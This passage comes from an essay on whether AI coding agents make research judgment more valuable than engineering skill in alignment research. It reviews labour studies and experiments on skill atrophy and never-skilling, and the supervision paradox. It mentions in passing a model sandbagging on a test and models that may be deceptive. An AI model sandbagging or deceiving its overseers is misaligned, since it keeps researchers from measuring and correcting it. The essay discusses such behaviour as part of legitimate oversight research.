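Sceptics might say that people call a skill "taste" only until a model learns it. The personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes moving from believing that taste would be the hardest ability for AI to replace to expecting AI to acquire it too. The sceptics would be partly right. Nanda's definition covers decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer, so a decision stops being a matter of taste once somebody finds a reliable method for it.

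People can define the parts of research judgment without mentioning AI, and then test whether models have them. Jaffe and Sherburn defined experimental taste as efficient use of computing time and kept that definition when a model beat the experts. Nanda argued that human beginners lack taste because they haven't had enough feedback. This explanation also gives a testable prediction that models should do best where feedback is fast and worst where it is slow or disputed. The evidence so far mostly fits. Models beat experts at designing experiments with a visible score, apparently lose about half their efficiency when the score is hidden, and are close to chance at choosing between safety proposals. These results come from different models and tests, so the pattern is only suggestive.

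This explanation would be less convincing if a model matched experienced researchers at choosing problems without fast feedback on its choices. Such a model might have learned taste by reading what good researchers wrote, as people partly do. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

For now, AI companies still seem to leave the biggest choices to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Training programmes are looking for judgment in people too, and about 394 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort took a test of research taste, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*

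## Whether engineering skill is losing value relative to research judgment

Some people in alignment think that researchers should now put less effort into programming and more into judgment. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI makes code much cheaper to produce.
2. Research needs judgment in combination with code, and extra code can't make up for poor judgment.
3. Judgment isn't getting cheaper.
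4. Therefore judgment gains value and coding loses it.

When people need two things together and one becomes plentiful, they will usually pay more for the other. So if AI makes code plentiful, research judgment will probably become more valuable relative to writing code. But people often extend this conclusion to engineering skill as a whole, which includes building and debugging the systems that experiments run on. AI could make it easy to write a script without making it easy to find out why a training run failed.

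"Value" is also ambiguous. It can mean what people spend on a skill, in wages or their own time, or how much worse the research would be without it. If an agent writes the scoring script for the sandbagging project in ten minutes instead of a day, the skill of writing such scripts loses most of its value in the first sense. But a wrong script still ruins the paper, so having somebody who can recognise one is as important as ever.

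Coding also used to be a good way to show employers what one could do. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied open-source projects run by public companies around the launch of GitHub Copilot. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye interprets this as people who were still building their careers turning to creative work because code had become a weaker sign of ability. Coding skill might therefore stop getting researchers interviews even if they still use it every day.

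### Which engineering skills are getting cheaper

AI has clearly reduced the effort needed to remember syntax, write boilerplate (the repetitive code that most programs need), draw plots and use unfamiliar libraries. The programmer and author Martin Fowler, quoted in Willison (2026), says "LLMs are eating specialty skills". He expects less demand for people who specialise in one layer of a software product, because skill at directing language models will matter more than knowing the details of a platform. Knowing every command of one plotting library is no longer worth much to an alignment researcher.

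It's less clear whether skill in system design, debugging large training runs, performance and security will lose value. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that make a research task easy to automate: easy checking, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data, and little need to combine different fields. Drawing a plot has all five. But if a training run on 500 GPUs starts giving slightly worse results after four days, the cause could be the data, a setting, a faulty chip or a rounding error, and each guess may take another day to test. An agent that does well on other tasks by trying thirty fixes would be too slow here.

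Security has a similar problem, because a vulnerable program runs normally until somebody attacks it. Mistakes in system design may take months to show up. Performance engineering seems easier to automate, since an agent can measure how long each training step takes and try hundreds of ways to shorten it.

Any of these skills could still lose value, though. AI systems found the causes of crashes both at Anthropic and in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. In both cases it was easy to tell that something was wrong and whether a fix had worked, because the run either crashed or didn't. Debugging skill will probably lose value first for failures like these, and later for runs that finish with a wrong answer.

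### Coding as a share of the project

Even much faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project. Suppose the sandbagging project takes 50 working days, 20 of them spent on coding. If agents make coding five times faster, it takes 4 days and the whole project takes 34, which makes the project about 1.47 times faster. Coding's share of the project falls from 40% to about 12%.

If coding takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 0.4, even instant coding would make the project only 1.67 times faster. If the project originally took 50 days, going from coding five times faster to ten times faster would save 2 days, while cutting the time spent on everything else by a tenth would save 3.

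Fast programmers lose some of their advantage when agents speed up everyone's coding. Suppose a strong programmer used to need 20 days to write code that took a weaker one 40. If agents make both five times faster, they need 4 days and 8, so the strong programmer's lead shrinks from 20 days to 4.

But only part of the other 30 days is spent on research judgment, because they also include waiting for GPUs, fixing failed runs, checking results and writing the paper. If checking the agent's code adds 6 days, the project takes 40 days and is only 1.25 times faster, and most of those extra days require engineering skill. Those 4 days are 12% of the project's time, but that share doesn't measure their importance, since one bug from them can waste the other 30.

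### From code to finished software

Something like this has already happened in commercial and open-source software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common, and compared what the two did afterwards.

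The further a measure of output was from typing code, the less AI raised it. With every type of tool combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases (versions packaged for users).

The figures for commits and releases aren't fully comparable. Demirer and colleagues couldn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents had no way to publish one. But commits also rose more than releases with tools that work alongside the developer, by 109% compared with 20%.

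Demirer and colleagues say the pattern arises because AI output and human effort are strong complements. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that people need the two in fixed proportions and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. For example, if code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If each is paid what an extra unit would add to output, doubling the code also cuts its share of total earnings from a half to a ninth. This illustrates the second premise and shows why the price of coding can fall so far when code becomes plentiful.

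The study has some weaknesses as a measure of finished work. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they were starting a large project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two coding tools without AI. They found long-run effects on commits of about zero and 23%, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the result. Releases also vary in size. A team that publishes once a month will have twelve releases a year whether each contains five new features or fifty. And the data end in December 2025, shortly after a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had sharply raised the number of commits among early users of Claude Code.

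The human effort in this study includes reviewing changes, merging them and preparing releases, so it isn't mostly research judgment. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, which are engineering jobs. The study is good evidence that writing code has stopped being the main limit, but much weaker evidence that judgment has replaced it.

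The number of new apps on four app marketplaces rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch didn't. Developers may have built apps nobody wanted, which would be a failure of judgment, or users may just need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

### Whether judgment is staying expensive

Africa, who reviewed the persona paper for Kirgis and colleagues, is one of the clearest defenders of the argument. In March 2026 he expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and he advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. He thought the bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions. For example, somebody has to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to know whether a test measures it. He wrote that three of his team's five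 research agendas still lacked the right questions. He expected AI to make the work of finding such questions perhaps twice as fast, with no larger speedup until about September 2027.

The first half of the forecast has held up fairly well for small experiments, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering by August. The second half oversimplifies judgment. Models already beat experts at designing experiments with a visible score, so that part of judgment is losing value, but choosing problems still looks hard for them. Africa has his own doubts, because he thinks taste might be a kind of reasoning that models can replace with search, and that better ways of checking alignment claims could suddenly make much of this work automatable.

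AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, takes the opposite view of the bottleneck. In its job advertisement *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, it describes leading researchers with promising ideas they can't get to, and says the field's problem is "capacity, not ideas". AE Studio sells engineering capacity, so it has an obvious reason to think this. But Africa himself reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sees key shortages of both smart executors and people with good views on what to pursue. Both views of the bottleneck could be right, since some teams have more good ideas than their engineers can test, while others have plenty of engineers but don't know what to test.

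### What alignment teams advertise for

Anthropic kept asking for the same engineering experience in its alignment job advertisements while its engineers went from writing nearly all of their code to writing a small part of it. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, from April 2024, and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was online in January 2026, both call for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering. Both also list experience with computing clusters and complex shared codebases as a further strength. If employers thought engineering had lost its value, we might expect them to stop asking for it.

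That might only mean that nobody rewrote the advertisement, but OpenAI's more recent advertisements also combine the two kinds of skill. In June 2026, OpenAI wanted alignment researchers with strong engineering skills, particularly in designing and optimising large machine-learning systems. In another advertisement that month, it sought people who could train, evaluate or debug large models and who also had "quantitative taste". By September, it was looking for "strong executors with excellent judgment" to work on agent safety.

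The engineering skills listed in these job advertisements are mostly ones that may keep their value, such as debugging large models and designing large systems, and none of the advertisements lists plotting. But they don't show whether an employer would prefer a brilliant engineer with average judgment or the reverse. The salary Anthropic offered for its position, $315,000 to $340,000, doesn't show this either, because it is for both skills together.

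These are also large companies with their own clusters and enormous shared codebases. A non-profit that runs small experiments through a company's paid service has much less use for someone who can debug a run on 500 GPUs. The large companies may also expect their hiring needs to change. Hiring managers and others told MATS in late 2025 that they expected demand to move from technical execution towards taste within two to five years, according to MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*.

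### Whether checking still takes an engineer

One objection is that a researcher who can't program can't tell whether the agent's program is right. On this view, engineering skill is as important as before, but researchers use it to check code rather than write it. LeadDev quotes Suproteem Sarkar, who studied Cursor's agent, on a similar possible shift from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents".

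Defenders of the argument can reply that checking takes less engineering than it seems. Someone can find the "Answer:" bug by reading raw replies without understanding any of the script, a task that depends more on scientific thinking than on knowing Python.

That reply works for the scoring script, where a person can read the inputs and outputs, but not as well for a training run. If a program accidentally trains the honest models on some of the test questions, their scores will look plausible, and the mistake is visible only in the code that selects the data. A researcher has to know that such leaks happen and where to look for them. A second model may catch the leak, but if the two models disagree, the researcher still has to decide whether to believe it. So engineering knowledge keeps much of its importance here, even as writing correct programs quickly matters less.

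### Whether cheap code creates more engineering work

Alternatively, people may want more code when it takes less work to write. A team that used to test its detector on 16 models might now test it on 160, build a platform to manage them, and need an engineer to keep the platform running. If the engineering for each experiment takes a fifth of the time it used to, total demand for engineering time will rise only if researchers run more than five times as many experiments or make them much more ambitious.

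Hiring data from ordinary companies are mixed. The more encouraging result comes from a study by researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft. According to Amor's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, they followed about 26,000 companies from 2018 to 2024 and compared those that adopted GitHub Copilot with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month. Skills such as communication, project management and knowledge of the business became about 5–13% more common among newly hired engineers, with no decline in coding skills. Both effects were larger at companies that used Copilot more widely.

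Here the companies seem to have wanted judgment and similar skills in addition to code, which fits the idea that the two are complements but not that coding is losing value. But companies that adopt new tools early tend to be richer and more technical, and may have been about to hire anyway. The researchers used statistical methods designed for this problem and found no sign in share prices that adopters were simply doing better. Still, Mar Carpanelli, one of the researchers, told Amor that the extra hiring partly reflected the kind of companies that adopted early. She also warned against extending the result past 2024, since agents can now complete whole tasks.

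*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses contract review dates to address the problem that companies choose whether and when to adopt AI tools. It covers 5,425 large companies that already used a GitHub service for managing code. Each company's review date was fixed before Copilot launched, and the review gave GitHub a chance to sell it Copilot. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

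Among companies that adopted because of the timing of their review, technical hiring fell by an estimated 36%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 65%. Hiring fell by about 35% for software engineers and about 45% for junior ones. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in hiring for people who build and run the underlying systems and infrastructure, whose work involves less coding. They also found no increase in departures.

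When Raymond and Dillon simply compared companies before and after adoption, employment of software engineers had *risen* by 1.8%. But those companies had already been growing, which is a good reason to trust the main result, despite its wide interval, more than the one from LinkedIn and GitHub. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the LinkedIn and GitHub figure measures whether a company hired at least one engineer in a month, and a company can do that more often while hiring fewer people overall.

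The contrast between software engineers and infrastructure staff is what we'd expect if AI were lowering the price of writing code but not of running large systems. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither study measured wages, the most direct evidence on price, and both mostly cover tools weaker than current agents.

Demand for engineering may respond more to cheaper code in alignment research than at these companies, because alignment research has a long list of experiments that nobody has had time to run. But a team on a fixed grant can't run ten times as many experiments just because code is cheap, since it still has to pay for GPUs and find time to read the results.

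### How long people stay in the loop

The most serious problem with the argument is that models may also overtake people at judgment. Judgment would then gain value only temporarily, perhaps losing it before someone who starts learning it now becomes good at it. Which skill is more worth learning therefore depends on how long people keep directing and checking the research.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could miss that target or meet it with a system that still needs a lot of help. Africa considers a slower, conservative case in which the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every seven months. He starts from 14.5 hours in March 2026, which he suspects is too high. A six-month research project takes one person about 1,000 hours, so models would need roughly six more doublings and would reach that length around September 2029.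 They would still succeed only half the time, and on tasks like METR's, which come with a clear goal, so people might keep choosing the problems for much longer.

Suppose a newcomer starting in January 2027 can learn either to debug training runs or to choose better experiments. Debugging takes 3 months to learn and then saves 4 days of work a month, while choosing better experiments takes 24 months to learn and then saves 10. These numbers are invented, but the difference in learning time fits Nanda's view that people acquire taste slowly.

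| People stay in the loop until | Days saved by debugging skill | Days saved by better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 44 | 0 |
| September 2029 | 116 | 80 |
| January 2035 | 372 | 720 |

In this example, judgment is worth two and a half times as much per month as engineering skill, but it provides more total value only if people remain involved in the research past about March 2030. Someone who expects OpenAI to hit its target should learn whatever becomes useful within weeks, even if that skill is losing value, while someone who expects a much slower transition has good reason to develop judgment.

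The table undervalues judgment because it treats the skill as arriving all at once after two years, when people actually develop it gradually. It also assumes that debugging skill will keep saving 4 days a month, but that saving will shrink as agents improve. If it fell to 2 days a month after the first year, judgment would overtake debugging in the second half of 2029 instead. The calculation is also quite different for an experienced researcher, who already has the judgment and can use it with agents straight away.

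People may also stay involved in alignment research after models can do the work without them. A company investigating whether a model is deceptive shouldn't rely on that model's own analysis, and a second model from the same developer may share its faults. People would still have to inspect some of the evidence, including the code that produced it, until they had a better way to establish that the models doing the research could be trusted.

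## Skill atrophy and skills that never form

People can keep checking AI-written research code only if they keep the skills to do it. An experienced researcher could lose those skills through lack of practice, and a newcomer who delegates from the start might never develop them. Both count as deskilling, the loss of human skill through automation, but they call for different remedies.

### Losing a skill and never having one

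Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. Suppose a researcher in 2023 could find out in an afternoon why a training run had produced suspiciously good results, because they had written dozens of data-loading scripts and knew where test questions tend to slip into the training data. After two years of leaving those scripts to agents, they need two days to find the same kind of leak.

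Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to learn a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Someone who joins the field in 2026 and has an agent write every scoring script may never have seen a script of their own mark a correct answer wrong. When a scoring error gives a model 25% on the biology test, they don't think to read the raw replies, and they start drafting a paper that wrongly claims the model was sandbagging.

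People can also lose a skill without harm if nobody needs it any more, either to do the work or to judge it. A researcher who forgets the commands of a plotting library can ask an AI assistant for a plot and look at it. In Anthropic's 2025 staff interviews, one person said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well.

Atrophy is easier to notice and fix than a skill that never formed. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, explains that the decline is visible because the person used to do well on the same assessments, and that the obvious remedy is to bring back the practice. A newcomer has no earlier results to compare with and may not know what they are missing. One senior engineer at Anthropic felt fairly safe using AI because they had learned software engineering "the hard way" and knew what a good answer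 should look like. They thought that if they had used AI earlier in their career, it would have taken a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

### The supervision paradox

The supervision paradox is the argument that using AI well requires the very skills that its use erodes. Anthropic calls it the "paradox of supervision", and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents. It rests on four premises:

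1. Work done with AI needs human checking.
2. Checking takes skill.
3. People gain and keep that skill by doing the work themselves.
4. People who use AI do less of the work themselves.

If all four are true, heavy users of AI will get worse at checking it. But there is a serious objection to each.

The best argument against the need to check an agent's code is the history of compilers. Early programmers wrote a processor's instructions by hand. Compilers now generate those instructions from readable code, and hardly anyone reads them. Researchers may soon have as little reason to read an agent's code as they have to read a compiler's output. One of Anthropic's engineers described learning to trust Claude Code the way they had learned to trust Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes and now use on their daily commute.

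Relying on a coding agent is less like relying on a compiler than it looks, because a compiler starts from a program whose meaning the programming language defines precisely, while a request to "score the replies" is much vaguer. So many people use the same compiler that somebody usually finds its mistakes, but an agent's script may only ever run for one paper. A wrong score is also harder to notice than a bad route from a navigation app, because it looks much like a right one, whereas the driver fails to arrive. And alignment researchers study whether models can be trusted, so they can't just assume it. Agents may well become as dependable as compilers for routine code long before anyone should trust them that much with code that decides a paper's conclusion.

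Another Anthropic engineer rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will go back to the way it was before Claude 3.5, and they didn't think it would. They are probably right, and this is a good answer to anyone who worries about being helpless without AI. But the paradox remains as long as somebody still has to check what AI writes. One of their colleagues worried about this, saying that weaker skills would mostly be a problem for using AI safely, not for working without it.

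The second premise doesn't always hold, since people can check some work they couldn't do, as with the "Answer:" bug. But other errors take experience to recognise. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was clever but dangerous, "the kind of thing a very talented junior engineer might propose". An engineer at that level would probably have accepted it.

On the third premise, people also learn in ways other than doing. A supervisor who reviews five students' code sees more bugs in a month than they would write in a year. Some of Anthropic's staff said that AI had helped them learn faster because they could explore and test ideas more quickly. Most of the experiments described below provide evidence on whether reviewing code and asking questions can replace writing it.

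The objection to the fourth premise is that AI also leads people to take on more work. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a researcher can run nine experiments in the time three used to take, they get three times as much practice at interpreting results, which is a large part of research judgment. But they get less practice at writing and debugging code. One engineer explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the whole system works by reading code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that they miss this when Claude takes them straight to the problem. Some engineers try to compensate by occasionally doing tasks themselves that they know Claude could do.

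Even if all four premises hold, agents might improve faster than people's skills decline. Suppose 10% of an agent's scripts contain a serious error and the researcher catches 80% of those errors, which leaves 2% of scripts with an undetected error. Two years later, a better agent makes serious errors in only 4% of its scripts, but the researcher is out of practice and catches only 40% of them. Now 2.4% of scripts have an undetected error, compared with 0.8% if the researcher had kept their old skill. These numbers are invented, but they show how a loss of skill can cancel the benefit of a better model without anyone noticing.

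### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI stops people from learning. Shen and Tamkin, who did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits. Alignment researchers use asynchronous programming, for instance, to send a model 500 test questions without waiting for each reply before sending the next.

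Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the developers a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. The other half had only web search and the written instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records and dealing with missing ones. They were told to work as fast as possible and then, without AI, took a 27-point quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a developer can easily fix a syntax error with a web search or an AI query.

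The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The two averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.738). If both groups' scores followed a bell curve, the average developer without AI would have scored higher than about 77% of those with it. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p = 0.010).

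The published figures for the size of the gap differ slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion. Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows the group without AI scoring about 65% instead of 67%, which fits the smaller number better.

The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.391), although all 26 completed both tasks and four of those without AI ran out of time. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a significant time saving. In that pilot, people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. The assistant may therefore have saved time in the pilot mostly on things unrelated to Trio.

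The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. A common mistake in Trio is to call a function without telling the program to wait for its result. Python then prints a warning, and someone who has to work out what the warning means learns a concept that the quiz tested.

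This is worrying for alignment research because people who check an agent's code need to know how to debug more than they need to remember a library's commands. A researcher who has never debugged a script that fails to wait for some replies might not think of that mistake when a model's score looks too low.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Alignment researchers have to learn new tools all the time, however experienced they are, so never-skilling could affect veterans as well as junior researchers. An Anthropic employee said that they used to explore every setting of a new tool to learn what it could do, but now asked AI how to use it and so lacked the expertise.

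### Six ways of using the assistant

The average for the AI group hides large differences. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
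| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI. The 12 people in the three low-scoring groups averaged about 33%, so they account for the whole gap between people with and without AI. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but didn't noticeably improve scores, which suggests that people learned from thinking about the code rather than entering it.

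Only two people in the study had agents write their code and then asked good questions about it, which is too few to conclude that researchers can work this way and still learn everything. Quiz scores varied by about 21 percentage points around each group's average (15.4 divided by 0.738), so an average of two scores could easily be off by 15 points.

The main problem is that people chose how to use the assistant, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming from another library could ask sharper questions about concepts, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost would keep asking the assistant to fix their code, so their low score might be due to their confusion rather than how they used AI. To find out whether these patterns of use affect learning, researchers would have to assign people to them at random.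 Anthropic also says in its summary that this part of the study doesn't establish a causal link.

Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, so the main comparison shows cause. But it covers a single session of about an hour and an immediate quiz, and research skills take months or years to develop. The developers received a flat $150 and had no particular reason to learn Trio, whereas a researcher who expects to use a library all year might read the explanations more carefully. The study also used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and the model is now old. Neither task involved designing an experiment or interpreting a result. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can stop people from learning a new tool, but it provides very little evidence about research judgment.

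### Agents, delayed quizzes and null results

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to make the problem worse, because people who use an agent don't have to think much about what to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, including some PhD students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent running on GPT-4.1 that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students did not know that they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

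The agent's users built better games in less time but understood them much less well. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot's users on 12 questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent's users did slightly better, but apparently only because they started with better code. Among people whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse.

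Balepur and colleagues also looked at how people reviewed the agent's edits. The seven who at least sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at least sometimes let edits through by sending the next request. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, despite having more background knowledge than the other agent users. These groups are as small and self-selected as those in Shen and Tamkin's study. Still, this is some evidence that people need to do the work themselves, because reviewing was the main task left to the agent's users.

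A student who can't say which functions are in their game may still be able to write another one, so poor understanding of one's own code doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill. But a researcher needs to understand the script behind a result to know whether to believe it, so the finding matters for verification even if the students lost no general ability. The finding may not apply to people who use agents every day, since the students built a single small website with a tool that Balepur and colleagues chose for them.

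People also seem to like working this way. The agent's users recognised that they understood their code less well, yet most would still choose an agent for new tasks. One student saw no point in learning material that AI could handle, and a researcher with a deadline has even more reason to think so.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether the gap in learning lasts beyond the session. They gave 55 computer science students three short C programming problems. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the problems, compared with 69% for students with ordinary web search. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap didn't close, though two days is a short time. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions,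 and forgetting those doesn't mean a student learned less programming.

Other studies have found no harm. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their coding but didn't significantly affect what they remembered immediately or a week later. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues that compared students working with no AI, with an AI tutor that gave advice but not solutions, and with a general-purpose model. Both kinds of AI raised exercise scores and reduced frustration, but neither improved learning or comprehension.

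*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared how well participants understood code with and without AI help. Comprehension scores averaged 3.22 with AI and 3.23 without. At least half of the answers in each condition were complete, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. AI may also have done little damage because the task itself required understanding the code, whereas a person can finish a coding task without understanding the program.

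*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined studies of programming and found significant effects on learning only when students could still use AI during the test, so their scores partly measured what the AI could do. Together, these studies give no good reason to think that ordinary access to AI helps people learn to program, and some reason to think that they learn less when AI writes the code. The harm isn't consistent enough to assume that it will affect every newcomer who uses AI.

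### Practice over several years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to people who practise with AI for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people solve programming problems and enter contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He also linked some users to the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, two elite contests that ban AI in their qualifying rounds and finals.

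After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces of AI use generally improved more slowly. Users whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer contest rating points, or about 6% of the average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached the elite contests. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached the collegiate finals, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though the result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055).

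Yao's explanation is that some people use AI as a substitute for practice, while others use it to practise better, for example by asking for hints. AI-free qualifying rounds would mostly let through the second group. This fits the split that Shen and Tamkin saw within their AI group, but both studies are weakened by the fact that people chose how to practise. Yao's measure could also misclassify individuals, since a careful programmer who tests everything before submitting would look like an AI user.

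The estimated loss of 6% is much smaller than the effects in the short experiments. This may be because Codeforces users practise voluntarily and want a higher rating, so they have good reason not to let AI do all the work. The competitions also have clearly defined problems and fast feedback, so people can easily notice when they aren't improving. A junior alignment researcher who judges their progress by how many experiments they finish could do very well by that measure while learning little.

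### Whether experienced researchers are losing skills

There is less evidence that skills atrophy than that they never form. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts at least three empirical studies of skill atrophy, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) warns that developers' skills gradually deteriorate without practice. Both cite Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence of atrophy, but its participants had no skill with Trio to lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) more cautiously describes the evidence on deskilling in software as limited to industry data and self-reports, with no causal evidence yet.

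Some of Anthropic's engineers do report atrophy. One was sure that their software engineering skills were declining but thought they could recover them if needed. This may be true, since people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But a researcher would have to notice the loss before deciding to relearn the skill, and they can't learn of it from errors they overlook.

The closest thing to a randomized test of atrophy comes from outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they stop trying sooner. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to do maths during a short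 experiment. If the same thing happens in research, someone who still knows how to trace a data leak might give up after twenty minutes, which would look like atrophy to an observer.

None of these studies tested alignment researchers, but a team could run a simple test of its own. Every six months, each member could get ten short scripts, some with planted errors, and an hour to find the errors without AI. If the scripts stayed equally difficult, a falling score would suggest atrophy or less willingness to persist. A newcomer whose score started low and was still low after a year of research might be a case of never-skilling, which might not show in the number of experiments they had finished.

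## What automation did to skill in other professions

Factories and power stations faced the supervision paradox decades before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to operators of industrial processes, such as chemical production, when a computer takes over routine control. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. The operator then has to handle the rare, hard cases without the everyday practice that used to prepare people for them.

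An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting by hand with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may perform like a beginner. The expert also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so they may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

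An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. A researcher who opens an agent's project after forty runs is in a similar position, although they can read the log.

Watching the machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that the most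 reliable systems may need the most operator training because their operators get so little practice.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's experiments, so it doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost. Later studies of pilots, doctors and accountants give a better idea of which skills people lose and how they discover the loss.

### Which flying skills survived

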